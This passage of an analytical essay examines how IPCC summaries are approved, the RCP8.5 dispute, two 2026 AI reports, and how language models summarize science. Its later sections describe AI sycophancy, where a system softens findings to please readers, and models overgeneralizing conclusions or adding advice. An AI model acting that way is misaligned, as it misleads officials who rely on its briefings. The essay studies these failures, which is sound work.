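Part of the increase comes from differences in the periods and scenarios being compared. AR5 was also more careful about what such a range meant. It called the range from its models only "likely", which allows up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside it.

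Observations have not yet contradicted the AR4 range. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* (Wilson, 2026) cites measurements that sea level rose by 2.1 mm a year from 1993 to 2002 and by 4.8 mm a year from 2014 to 2023. If it kept rising at the 2014–2023 rate, the total by the 2090s would be roughly 45 cm, which is inside the range. But the rate more than doubled in two decades, so it would be unwise to assume it will stay constant.

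### Caution from scientists and caution from governments

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" by making less alarming predictions. Their examples include the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found under-prediction, particularly in Working Group I's assessments, more often than over-prediction. They suggest that this tendency comes from scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation, which make a dramatic conclusion feel less professional than a mild one. Wilson adds that an underestimate is less likely than an overestimate to damage a scientist's reputation, especially when hostile commentators are looking for exaggeration.

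RealClimate (2019), a blog written by climate scientists, argues instead that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The sea-level range fits this explanation well, because the authors left out a process they had no accepted way to calculate. The two explanations could be tested against each other. Authors who avoid drama should leave out alarming findings more readily than reassuring ones with equally good evidence, whereas authors who prefer numbers should leave out both kinds if nobody has quantified them. The selected cases that Brysse and colleagues discuss cannot settle the question.

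PBL's audit also makes it hard to describe the whole IPCC as cautious. In the same assessment cycle, Working Group I published a sea-level range that left out an important source of further rise, while Working Group II selected mostly harmful impacts and sometimes gave only the upper end of a range. Critics can therefore find excessive caution in Working Group I's volume and alarmism in Working Group II's.

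Comparing a chapter with the SPM helps show whether authors or governments introduced the caution. The AR4 chapter on climate projections gave the same range of 18 to 59 cm for sea-level rise, with the same exclusion, so delegates did not add the exclusion in the plenary. When a chapter supports a strong statement and only the approved SPM is weaker, governments are the more likely cause, as with some of the changes that participants and observers describe. When authors soften a draft because they expect objections from governments, both contribute to the caution.

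An IPCC reform that took approval away from governments would remove the caution they add in the plenary, but scientists would still hesitate over findings that are alarming or hard to quantify.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

The charge of alarmism has recently centred on RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that modellers published in 2011. It assumes no climate policy and a large expansion of coal. AR5 projected that it would cause 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that the developers of RCP8.5 meant it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. Some research papers nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of taking no further action.

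In May 2025 a White House executive order listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. In April 2026 the scientists who design scenarios for climate models published a new set and wrote that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor had become implausible. The following month President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission. It assesses scenarios but does not produce them, and the new set came from a separate research programme.

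The AR5 projection was also conditional. It estimated how much the planet would warm *if* emissions followed RCP8.5, so lower emissions do not show it to be wrong. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, and then grew more slowly. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new set of scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that such a future was not implausible in 2010, but that the world had since curbed emissions enough to rule it out. The paper on the new set cites the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. The new high scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100. The lowest now peaks at about 1.7°C, so the set no longer includes the most hopeful futures either.

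The critics have a point about how people used RCP8.5. A study that presents damage under that scenario as the likely future exaggerates the risk, even if its calculations are correct. The IPCC could have done more to prevent this. A chapter in Working Group I's 2021 report described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, but that report's SPM gave projections for the scenario without repeating this. The SPM of the 2023 Synthesis Report did state, in a footnote, that very high emissions had become less likely but could not be ruled out.

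Removing the scenario altogether would have left planners without information they need about warming above 4°C, which could happen even with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected. PBL proposed that AR5 put the worst risks in a separate section, which would have let the IPCC keep this information without suggesting that it described the most probable future.

### What hindsight can test

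Of the findings that authors correctly call 90% probable, about one in ten should still turn out false. If an SPM contained 20 independent findings with exactly that probability, two would fail on average, and the chance that all 20 came true would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Two failures would therefore be consistent with the authors' probabilities. Eight or more would suggest that the authors had been overconfident, because with well-judged probabilities that would happen less than once in 2,000 times.

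Many IPCC findings rely on the same models and observations, though, so one mistaken assumption could make several fail together. A fair test would also need a list of findings chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. If people start from a surprise, such as ice sheets losing mass faster than expected, and then look up what the IPCC had said, they will overestimate how often its findings fail.

Whether a projection looks accurate can also depend on the period chosen for the comparison. AR4's SPM projected warming of about 0.2°C per decade over the next two decades. Wilson calculated the trend for overlapping 20-year periods and got 0.21°C per decade for 2003–2022 but 0.27°C for 2005–2024. The projection looks almost exact against the first period and too low against the second, although they share 18 of their 20 years. Natural variation can easily cause such a difference, and 2023 was an unusually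 hot year.

Some findings cannot be scored. The African yield statement was for 2020, and that date has passed, but a reduction of "up to 50%" in some countries would have been consistent with a bad drought, a mild one or none. Yields in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia had already fallen by nearly 70% in individual years between 2000 and 2006.

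## Whether governments should approve the text, and two AI reports that do without it

Governments take a week or two to approve a summary, and authors sometimes lose their most informative findings in the process. Supporters think approval is still worthwhile because governments make more use of a text they have agreed to. Other expert bodies, including two that reported on AI in 2026, publish summaries without government approval.

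### The argument for approval

The argument has three premises:

1. A government that agrees every line of a summary understands it.
2. A government that has agreed a summary cannot easily disown it.
3. A government that understands a summary and cannot disown it is more likely to use it.

Together they support the conclusion that approval increases use. To justify approval, the increase also has to outweigh whatever governments remove. Suppose officials would use an unapproved summary with probability *u* and an approved one with probability *v*, and that approval removes a share *r* of the useful content. Approval is then worthwhile if

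*v* × (1 − *r*) > *u*

If approval removes a tenth of the content, officials have to be about 11% more likely to use the summary to make up for the loss. The section on international cooperation lost about three quarters of its text in Berlin in 2014, so officials would have to be four times as likely to use what remained. That is impossible if the chance that they would use the full version was already above one in four. This model is crude because some sentences matter more than others and delegates also add useful material, but light editing is still much easier to justify than deleting most of a topic.

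Delegates who spend a week questioning the authors probably understand the text. But most governments said little during the AR6 approvals, and a delegate's knowledge does not automatically reach ministers or parliaments. Few British MPs knew when emissions had to peak, although governments had approved a sentence about it. Two governments may also agree to a vague sentence because each reads it differently, and then their agreement is not evidence of a shared understanding.

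### Four governments and the 1.5°C report

Governments approved the SPM of the special report on 1.5°C in October 2018. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, four of them would not let the conference "welcome" the report.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* describes the dispute. The small island states, the least developed countries, the EU and many others wanted the conference's scientific advisory body to welcome the report instead of merely "noting" it. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed this. The US said the IPCC's acceptance of the report did not imply that the US had endorsed it. Delegates considered a compromise that would welcome only "the effort of the IPCC experts", but many countries rejected it, and the body put the matter off until its next session.

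Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* quotes the US State Department's explanation that the US was willing to note the report and thank the scientists, but not to welcome it, because that "would denote endorsement". When governments approved the SPM in October, the department had already pointed out that they had not discussed the chapters line by line. That was true, but it did not explain why the US should avoid endorsing the SPM, which its delegates had gone through line by line.

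In October, Saudi Arabia dropped its objections only when it faced being singled out as the one country blocking the summary. After the dispute in Katowice, it repeated its delegate's October arguments about gaps in the research on the costs and benefits of cutting emissions.

The four governments did not strictly contradict themselves. Approving an SPM means agreeing that it reflects the underlying report, and a government can do that without wanting the report to guide a negotiation. Approval therefore commits governments to less than its supporters tend to assume. Having approved the text did make the refusal more awkward. Saleem Huq, the director of a climate research centre in Bangladesh, told Scientific American it was "amazing" that countries which had accepted the report now did not want to acknowledge it. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Approving a text makes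 it harder for a government to disown it later, but in 2018 not hard enough to stop four governments from doing so.

The dispute ended the following June in Bonn. The advisory body thanked the IPCC for a report that "reflects the best available science", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 27 June 2019*. That wording is arguably stronger praise than "welcome" would have been.

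It is harder to test whether approval makes governments more likely to use a summary. Ronny Jumeau, who had negotiated for Seychelles in Paris, complained in Katowice that people were negotiating "as if the 1.5 report never came out". The US decided to leave the IPCC after three decades of approving its summaries. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* quotes the Trump administration describing the IPCC and other bodies it was leaving as "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful". But neither case shows what would have happened without approval, because governments approve every SPM and there is no unapproved one to compare.

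### What a consensus leaves out

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argues that governments now need a full exploration of uncertainty more than another consensus. Emphasizing agreement draws attention to the expected outcome, and people making policy then fix on the number attached to it. Policymakers also need to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus may play down.

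Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints long extracts from the article. Oppenheimer and his co-authors credit the IPCC's first assessment with helping to bring about the UN climate convention. Their main example is the sea-level range in AR4, which left out any further acceleration in the flow of ice. They add that the third assessment's SPM had given a numerical estimate of what the West Antarctic Ice Sheet might add to sea level after 2100, but Working Group I's AR4 summary did not mention the ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. Models could not represent it well, but AR4's authors could have surveyed experts or extrapolated from observations.

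The extracts also describe a precedent from ozone research. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss in the upper atmosphere with models that left out certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had discounted. Some scientists worried about the omission, but the assessments generally played it down. In 1985 researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which the missing reactions turned out to explain.

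A letter published in January 2008, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, called several of these statements misleading. It objected to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led Working Group I to understate the risk of a large rise in sea level. The SPM did state what the range excluded, but many commentators ignored this, as Oppenheimer and his co-authors would have predicted.

Their criticism applies mainly to consensus among scientists, who had set the sea-level range before the plenary. Governments do a different kind of damage when they remove a true finding to reach consensus, as they did with the figures on income groups in Berlin. Someone who wants to abolish government approval needs evidence of that damage, which examples of cautious scientists do not provide.

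In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme reviews the arguments for and against seeking agreement among experts. The argument for it is that competent people who reason properly from the same evidence will reach the same conclusion, so disagreement suggests bias or a lack of effort. But Hulme cites an experiment in which similarly qualified groups analysed identical data and reached quite different conclusions. Requiring agreement can also make experts settle too early in order to protect the group's authority.

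Hulme notes that the IPCC's defenders and many of its critics both assume a finding's authority depends on everyone agreeing with it. On that assumption, a single credible dissenter is enough to undermine the finding. An organisation that openly reported disagreement would be less exposed to this attack.

### Whether a summary can avoid value judgements

If scientists could write a summary without making any moral or political judgements, governments would have little reason to bargain over it. The value-free ideal is philosophers' name for the hope that scientists can avoid such judgements. Dressel's *Inductive risk* discusses a version in which scientists should avoid significant judgements of this kind as far as possible when making scientific choices.

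The best-known objection starts from the fact that scientists have to decide when the evidence is good enough. Suppose they must say whether a chemical causes cancer. If they wrongly say yes, a harmless industry may close. If they wrongly say no, people remain exposed to a poison. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, *M* the harm from a missed danger, and *p* the probability that the chemical causes cancer. Saying yes does less expected harm than saying no when

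*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, scientists should say yes when *p* is above 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, they should say yes when *p* is above 10%. Research can supply *p*, but how bad each mistake would be is partly a moral question.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies that scientists can report a range, show what several models give, or state what follows from an assumption without endorsing it, instead of answering yes or no. If they keep weakening a claim, they eventually reach one as well established as "coal burns", for which nobody needs to weigh the harm of being wrong. Elected politicians can then decide how much risk to accept. Betz's example is the IPCC's 2010 guidance note, under which authors say less when they know less, down to reporting only that a process is poorly understood.

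The philosopher Heather Douglas had anticipated this reply. Scientists can also be wrong about how uncertain they are, so they still have to decide whether an estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that they can hedge the estimate as well. At the extreme, they can admit that they do not know what a policy would do.

Other philosophers have objected that the IPCC's practice does not support Betz's argument, and its reports provide evidence for their objection. IPCC authors do not hedge until nothing is in doubt, because the result would be useless. A government cannot plan a harbour if it is told only that sea level will change by between minus one and plus ten metres. AR6 gave 5°C as the upper end of the very likely range for climate sensitivity, although its authors had only medium confidence in that limit, evidently because they judged an uncertain limit more useful than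 none.

The AR4 sea-level range is a harder case for both sides. Betz could count it as a success, since AR4 stated exactly what its figures excluded. But requiring a basis in published literature before including a process is itself a choice between two risks, because a stricter standard keeps out more false alarms but also more true warnings.

Choosing which findings to include is a bigger problem for an SPM than hedging them. Betz defends a claim about how scientists *justify* findings, and allows that values may help decide which questions they study. An SPM has room for only a small part of what the chapters contain. Somebody has to decide whether crop failures in Africa matter more than longer growing seasons in Canada, and they can't avoid that decision by wording the findings carefully. A summary could therefore satisfy Betz's ideal in every sentence and still reflect its writers'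 values in what it includes.

Scientists who have written for the IPCC are divided in this way. In interviews reported in *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant*, they supported the value-free ideal as a goal, but it conflicted with their views on scientists' moral responsibility and their wish to be relevant to policy. Matthew Brown suggests that most, but not all, philosophers who specialise in the question reject the ideal.

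Rejecting it does not mean that scientists should make society's choices. *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like* (Carrier, 2021) proposes that advisers state values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages that serve different social goals.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, develop a similar idea for large assessments. Ottmar Edenhofer had co-chaired the working group whose figures governments deleted in Berlin. Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that nobody can judge a goal separately from the means of reaching it, because the consequences of the means may change people's minds about the goal. In their hypothetical example, governments want to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. They tax carbon and subsidise renewables, which greatly expands bioenergy. Growing the crops takes up land, which releases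 more greenhouse gases and raises food prices. Governments then have to add food security to their goals, and may even reconsider the 2°C limit.

Under this proposal, researchers and the people affected would first work out what the problem is. The researchers would then set out several options with the costs, side effects and benefits of each, and politicians would choose among them. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think Working Group III already does this to some extent, and admit that doing it fully would be hard work.

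A map of routes works better than a single recommendation when goals are disputed. But someone still has to choose which routes to map, and a government that dislikes one can object to it in the plenary, just as it can object to a sentence.

### Proposals for changing approval

Critics have suggested changes to how governments approve the text and how experts reach agreement. The InterAcademy Council thought governments could approve the SPM section by section. Oppenheimer and his co-authors wanted more short reports on particular risks, perhaps from competing teams, and full assessments no more than once a decade. Hulme favours formal procedures for showing disagreement, such as votes, structured surveys of experts and minority reports.

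| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Let the authors decide the final wording | Governments can block true findings | Governments have less reason to read the text closely or stand by it |
| Approve the SPM by section | Sessions exhaust delegates and authors | One disputed sentence can hold up a whole section |
| Publish minority views | Participants reach agreement by deleting text | Opponents can use any dissent to dismiss a finding |
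| Survey experts or let them vote | A consensus hides how far they disagree | The result depends on who takes part |
| Commission competing teams | Readers fix on one estimate | Governments can pick the team they prefer |
| Map several policy routes | A summary takes goals for granted | The choice of routes still reflects values |

Hulme defends voting by comparing the IPCC to courts and parliaments, which have authority without being unanimous. But a court can enforce a majority ruling on the losing side, while the IPCC can only persuade, and a government that lost a vote would find it easier to ignore the result. This matters less for a vote among experts, because its purpose would be to tell readers how many experts accept a claim.

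Recording minority views is the most promising of these changes to approval, partly because the IPCC's rules already allow it. If a chair offered early in the week, before exhaustion set in, to record an objection in a footnote, the authors would have an alternative to cutting the text. The Saudi retreat in October 2018 suggests that a lone objector might then back down. A government that wanted publicity for its opposition would accept the footnote, but readers would still get the finding and learn that one country rejected it. The offer would not help when many countries object, as they did in Berlin, because a footnote naming dozens of governments would make the finding look much weaker.

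Giving the authors the last word would remove the veto entirely. The IPCC has never tried this, but the two recent reports on AI used a similar process.

### Two reports on AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesises the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how to make them safe. The countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in the UK, mandated the series. For this edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The more than 100 experts who contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, had full discretion over the content.

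In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel's preliminary report (2026) came out in July. Like the IPCC, the panel aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but its members "exercised full discretion" over what to include in the report.

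| | IPCC SPM | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in the text | Agree every line with the authors | Nominate advisers | None |
| Who decides the content | Governments and authors together | The experts | The panel's 40 members |
| What a government commits itself to | That the summary reflects the underlying report | Nothing | Nothing |

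Speed is one reason for doing without approval. The UN panel has to report every year, while an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The UN panel's report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold in a year and more than a thousandfold in six. But the plenary takes up very little of the IPCC's cycle. An annual report could have a short approval session if governments agreed in advance when to hold it, which the IPCC's members have failed to do for AR7.

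The two AI reports differ in emphasis because they have different remits. The first concentrates on risks and safety, while the second also covers benefits, which its executive summary describes as potentially "enormous". Bengio and three other members of the UN panel (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) are also listed as authors of the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate teams would be.

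### How the UN panel reports uncertainty and disagreement

The executive summary of the UN report has no scale like the IPCC's for likelihood or confidence. It uses "may", "could" and "likely" without defining them. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but an official cannot tell whether the panel thinks the chance is 1% or 40%, or over what period. IPCC authors would at least have had to rate the evidence and the agreement behind such a finding. The summary also uses "may" for a much more modest claim, that AI tools have cut the work of screening research papers by about 60% in some settings.

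The summary is more precise when it reports measurements. It also states plainly that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems do not exist. Delegates in a plenary might well have asked to qualify that sentence.

The report shows almost no disagreement among the panel's members. The General Assembly asked the panel to document both consensus and disagreement, but the executive summary identifies no point on which experts differ. According to the disclaimer at the front, the report represents a "broad consensus" and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The disclaimer gives no threshold for "broad", so readers cannot tell a sentence that all 40 members support from one that ten reject. The rule sensibly lets the panel publish without giving any member a veto, but it hides the dissent that Hulme wanted to make visible. The panel could easily fix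 this by printing the number of members who support each main finding.

The disclaimer also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Governments reading the text line by line would probably have caught the mistake.

The report says it covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. Its executive summary also leaves out things officials would want. It says "concrete next steps" exist to close the gaps it describes, but specifies little beyond investment in countries' ability to shape, evaluate and use AI.

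The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report* for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report was published on 1 July, so delegates had less than a week to read it, whereas IPCC delegates receive a draft of their summary well before the plenary. The report's web page has the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. Many delegates probably relied on the summary alone. Supplying a report to a meeting does not show that any government changed its position because of it. Similarly, the mandate for the International AI Safety Report shows only that governments wanted a report.

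### Critics of the UN panel

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, assessed the panel's design in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published three weeks before the panel reported. He argues that such a body needs scientific credibility, which depends on independence, and political legitimacy, which depends on governments feeling that it responds to their priorities. Nobody trusts the science if governments interfere too much, but governments may ignore the work if they have no connection to it.

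Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented the side that wanted more involvement, so his concern about legitimacy is not surprising, but the IPCC's history supports it. Poorer countries have used the approval plenary to make up for their smaller influence over the chapters, and the UN panel gives them no equivalent.

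Independence from governments also does not guarantee independence from companies. Industry funds much AI research, and Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. The founding resolution did not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure, whereas at the IPCC, member governments decide matters such as the conflict-of-interest policy.

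In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the published text, particularly its definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". He compares the definition with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU.

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Mentions that people design the system |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People | Yes |
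| OECD, 2023 | Not specified ("explicit or implicit") | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not specified ("explicit or implicit") | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

Salvaggio argues that a definition that leaves out developers makes it harder to hold them responsible, and that governments will copy the omission into their policies. He also objects that the panel illustrates harms mostly with language models and benefits with other kinds of AI.

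The criticism of the definition is fair but somewhat overstated. As he acknowledges, the report attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". The executive summary also discusses how few companies and countries control the technology. His point about the examples is stronger. The executive summary describes progress in conversation, coding and reasoning, then says that "these gains" have unlocked useful applications. Its first example is AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the structure of proteins. A reader could easily credit chatbots with a benefit that came from a different kind of AI. The summary distorts through emphasis here, even though no government took part in negotiating it.

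Government approval might have improved some parts of this text and damaged others. Delegates from EU countries, whose law describes AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, would have had reason to ask for the missing word. But the executive summary also reports that the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15%, and warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture". Governments might have deleted both passages, since in Berlin they deleted figures that compared countries in much milder terms.

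## What happens when an AI system writes the summary

An official too busy to read an IPCC report or its SPM can paste either into a chatbot and ask for a one-page summary. No authors or delegates take part, and often only the official sees the result. Researchers have tested how language models summarize scientific texts and how they use the probability words the IPCC relies on. When an AI system has also made the discovery, even specialists may struggle to check the summary. Two cryptography cases from November and December 2026 show how much such checks depend on what the developer publishes.

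### Qualifications that models drop

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 machine-written summaries with their sources, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They used ten models. Four were in wide use in January 2024, and the other six were newer ones that they tested in March 2025. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

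- It applied a finding to a whole category, such as patients in general, instead of to the people in the study or a stated share of them.
- It put a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the sample.
- It recommended an action.

The odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the machine summaries as in the original abstracts. One abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

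The IPCC's neutrality rule is meant to keep out recommendations. Claude 2 turned one abstract's claim that its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators" into advice that they "should consider" more formal designs. The four older models made such changes in no more than 5% of their summaries.

Telling the model not to introduce any inaccuracies mostly made its summaries worse. The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion.

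| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Summaries with a broad conclusion, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. However, many chat interfaces do not let users change the setting.

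Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries of the 100 articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries as in the experts'. If a fifth of the experts' summaries had been broad, for example, about 55% of the machine summaries would have been. But this comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

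The measure probably also exaggerates the harm. For the four older models, the number of summaries that were broader than their source equals the number that switched from past to present tense, whatever the model was asked to do, so the score may largely reflect tense. An SPM is also written mostly in the present tense, which is legitimate when the evidence covers more than one sample. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified.

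All ten models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The differences between models are more useful. Given the same abstracts and the same request for accuracy, one model produced 24 broad summaries and another produced 93, so a ministry needs results for the specific system it plans to buy.

### What models mean by "likely"

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions. Each model answered ten times per expression, and the researchers compared the averages with those from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and mostly gave similar numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

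An AI model can use probability terms as the public does and still differ from the IPCC. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines earlier studies of people and puts "very likely" at about 85%, whereas the IPCC reserves the term for 90% or more. A model that follows everyday usage could therefore write "very likely" where an IPCC author would have to write "likely". An official who reads both an SPM and an AI briefing would then see the same words used with different meanings.

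Petridis and colleagues left a qualification out of their own abstract. It reports a "systematic upward bias for negative expressions" such as "unlikely". In the results section, the models' numbers are higher than people's for positive expressions too. The extra bias for negative ones averages about two percentage points, and Petridis and colleagues call it "suggestive rather than established". A chatbot or a busy adviser reading only the abstract would pass on the firmer version.

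When the researchers asked for an explanation along with the number, most models became more consistent with themselves but differed more from each other. So an official who gets the same answer from a chatbot five times has learned little about whether the answer is right.

Another test checked whether models use the words consistently in both directions. A model chose a word for a given number, then in a separate query gave a number for that word. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. This matters if one system writes a briefing in words and another converts the words back into figures for a table of risks.

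The subject of a sentence can also affect the probability a model assigns to a word like "likely". In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to interpret 14 expressions in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", then tested language models. According to Petridis and colleagues, the models gave the same expression a higher probability when it came with a statement they treated as true than with one they treated as false. People did this too, but much less. If current models still do this, a minister could be given a lower probability than the scientists intended when they called a surprising new finding "likely". This is an inference from sentences about everyday facts, but governments often want a new assessment because of surprising findings.

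### Whether models can reproduce confidence grades

*ClimateX* (2023) tested how accurately models could assess the confidence grades that IPCC authors had given to a collection of sentences from the AR6 reports. Recent SPMs use this confidence scale more than any other. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) used the same collection to study models that reason at length before answering, and found that too much reasoning made their confidence less well calibrated.

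Even a high score on this test would be hard to interpret. The AR6 reports are public, so a model may have seen the sentences and their grades in training. A single sentence also contains none of the evidence IPCC authors use to grade it. A model could learn which kinds of sentences usually get "high confidence" without being able to assess any research.

Researchers could run a fairer test with AR7 by giving a model the studies a chapter draws on before the chapter is published, recording the model's grade, and later comparing it with the authors' grade. They would have to allow for disagreement among the authors, who do not apply the scale uniformly.

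All these experiments measure what a model writes or how it interprets a word. A trial with officials would have to measure what they believe after reading a briefing. Researchers could give some officials an AI-written briefing and others a human-written one, then ask both groups what the source concluded and how sure its authors were.

### Why a system might write what its readers will accept

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to tell people what they want to hear. It can develop without anyone intending it, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings. A model produces several answers, people mark the ones they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This rewards accuracy when raters can check the facts, but otherwise they have to judge an answer by qualities such as clarity, confidence and agreement with what they already think.

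A simple model shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose a system can state a finding accurately or soften it to suit the reader. A rater who notices the softening scores it *P* points below the accurate version. A rater who does not notice scores it *G* points above, because it is more agreeable. If raters notice with probability *q*, the softened version gets the higher average score when

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *P*)

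If the penalty is nine times the gain, raters reward softening on average when they notice it less than 10% of the time. Specialists who notice one case in five would therefore discourage it, while officials who notice one in twenty would encourage it. When nobody can follow the underlying reasoning, the chance of noticing is close to zero, and almost any preference for welcome news is enough to encourage softening. The formula is an illustration, not a measurement. Developers can also train models on problems with known answers, which makes errors easier to catch, but many policy questions have no known answer.

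Some evidence supports parts of this. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies in which training on human ratings led models to express unwarranted confidence or to hedge less. They suggest that raters may mark down cautious or complex answers, and that this could explain the broad conclusions in their own experiment. As support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. But Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were finished products and did at least as well, so the comparison is weak evidence.

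Other research, reviewed by Petridis and colleagues, found that people overestimate how accurate models' answers are, and that longer explanations make them more confident in an answer whether or not it is right. Ratings from such readers would favour long, confident answers. This research is about readers' confidence, and does not show that a model would slant a finding towards a particular minister's politics.

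IPCC authors soften sentences in advance too, when they expect a government to object, but researchers can compare at least the later drafts. If a model learned this habit in training, there is no earlier draft of its briefing to compare. The plenary also includes many governments with conflicting interests, so when one wants a finding removed, others can defend it. In a private conversation with a chatbot, no other government is present to object.

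### A discovery that outsiders could assess

Encryption depends on mathematical problems too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, an article in the cybersecurity publication The Record, one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers.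 CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the main finding with its conditions:

- The attack needs a quantum computer and works on certain problems about module lattices, the structured kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with conventional computers on any mainstream lattice system.
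- As one measure of the lattice's size, *n*, increases, the work needed to break it grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.
- ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256. Breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which are already out of reach.
- CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will make the standards any cheaper to break. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break existing systems much more easily.

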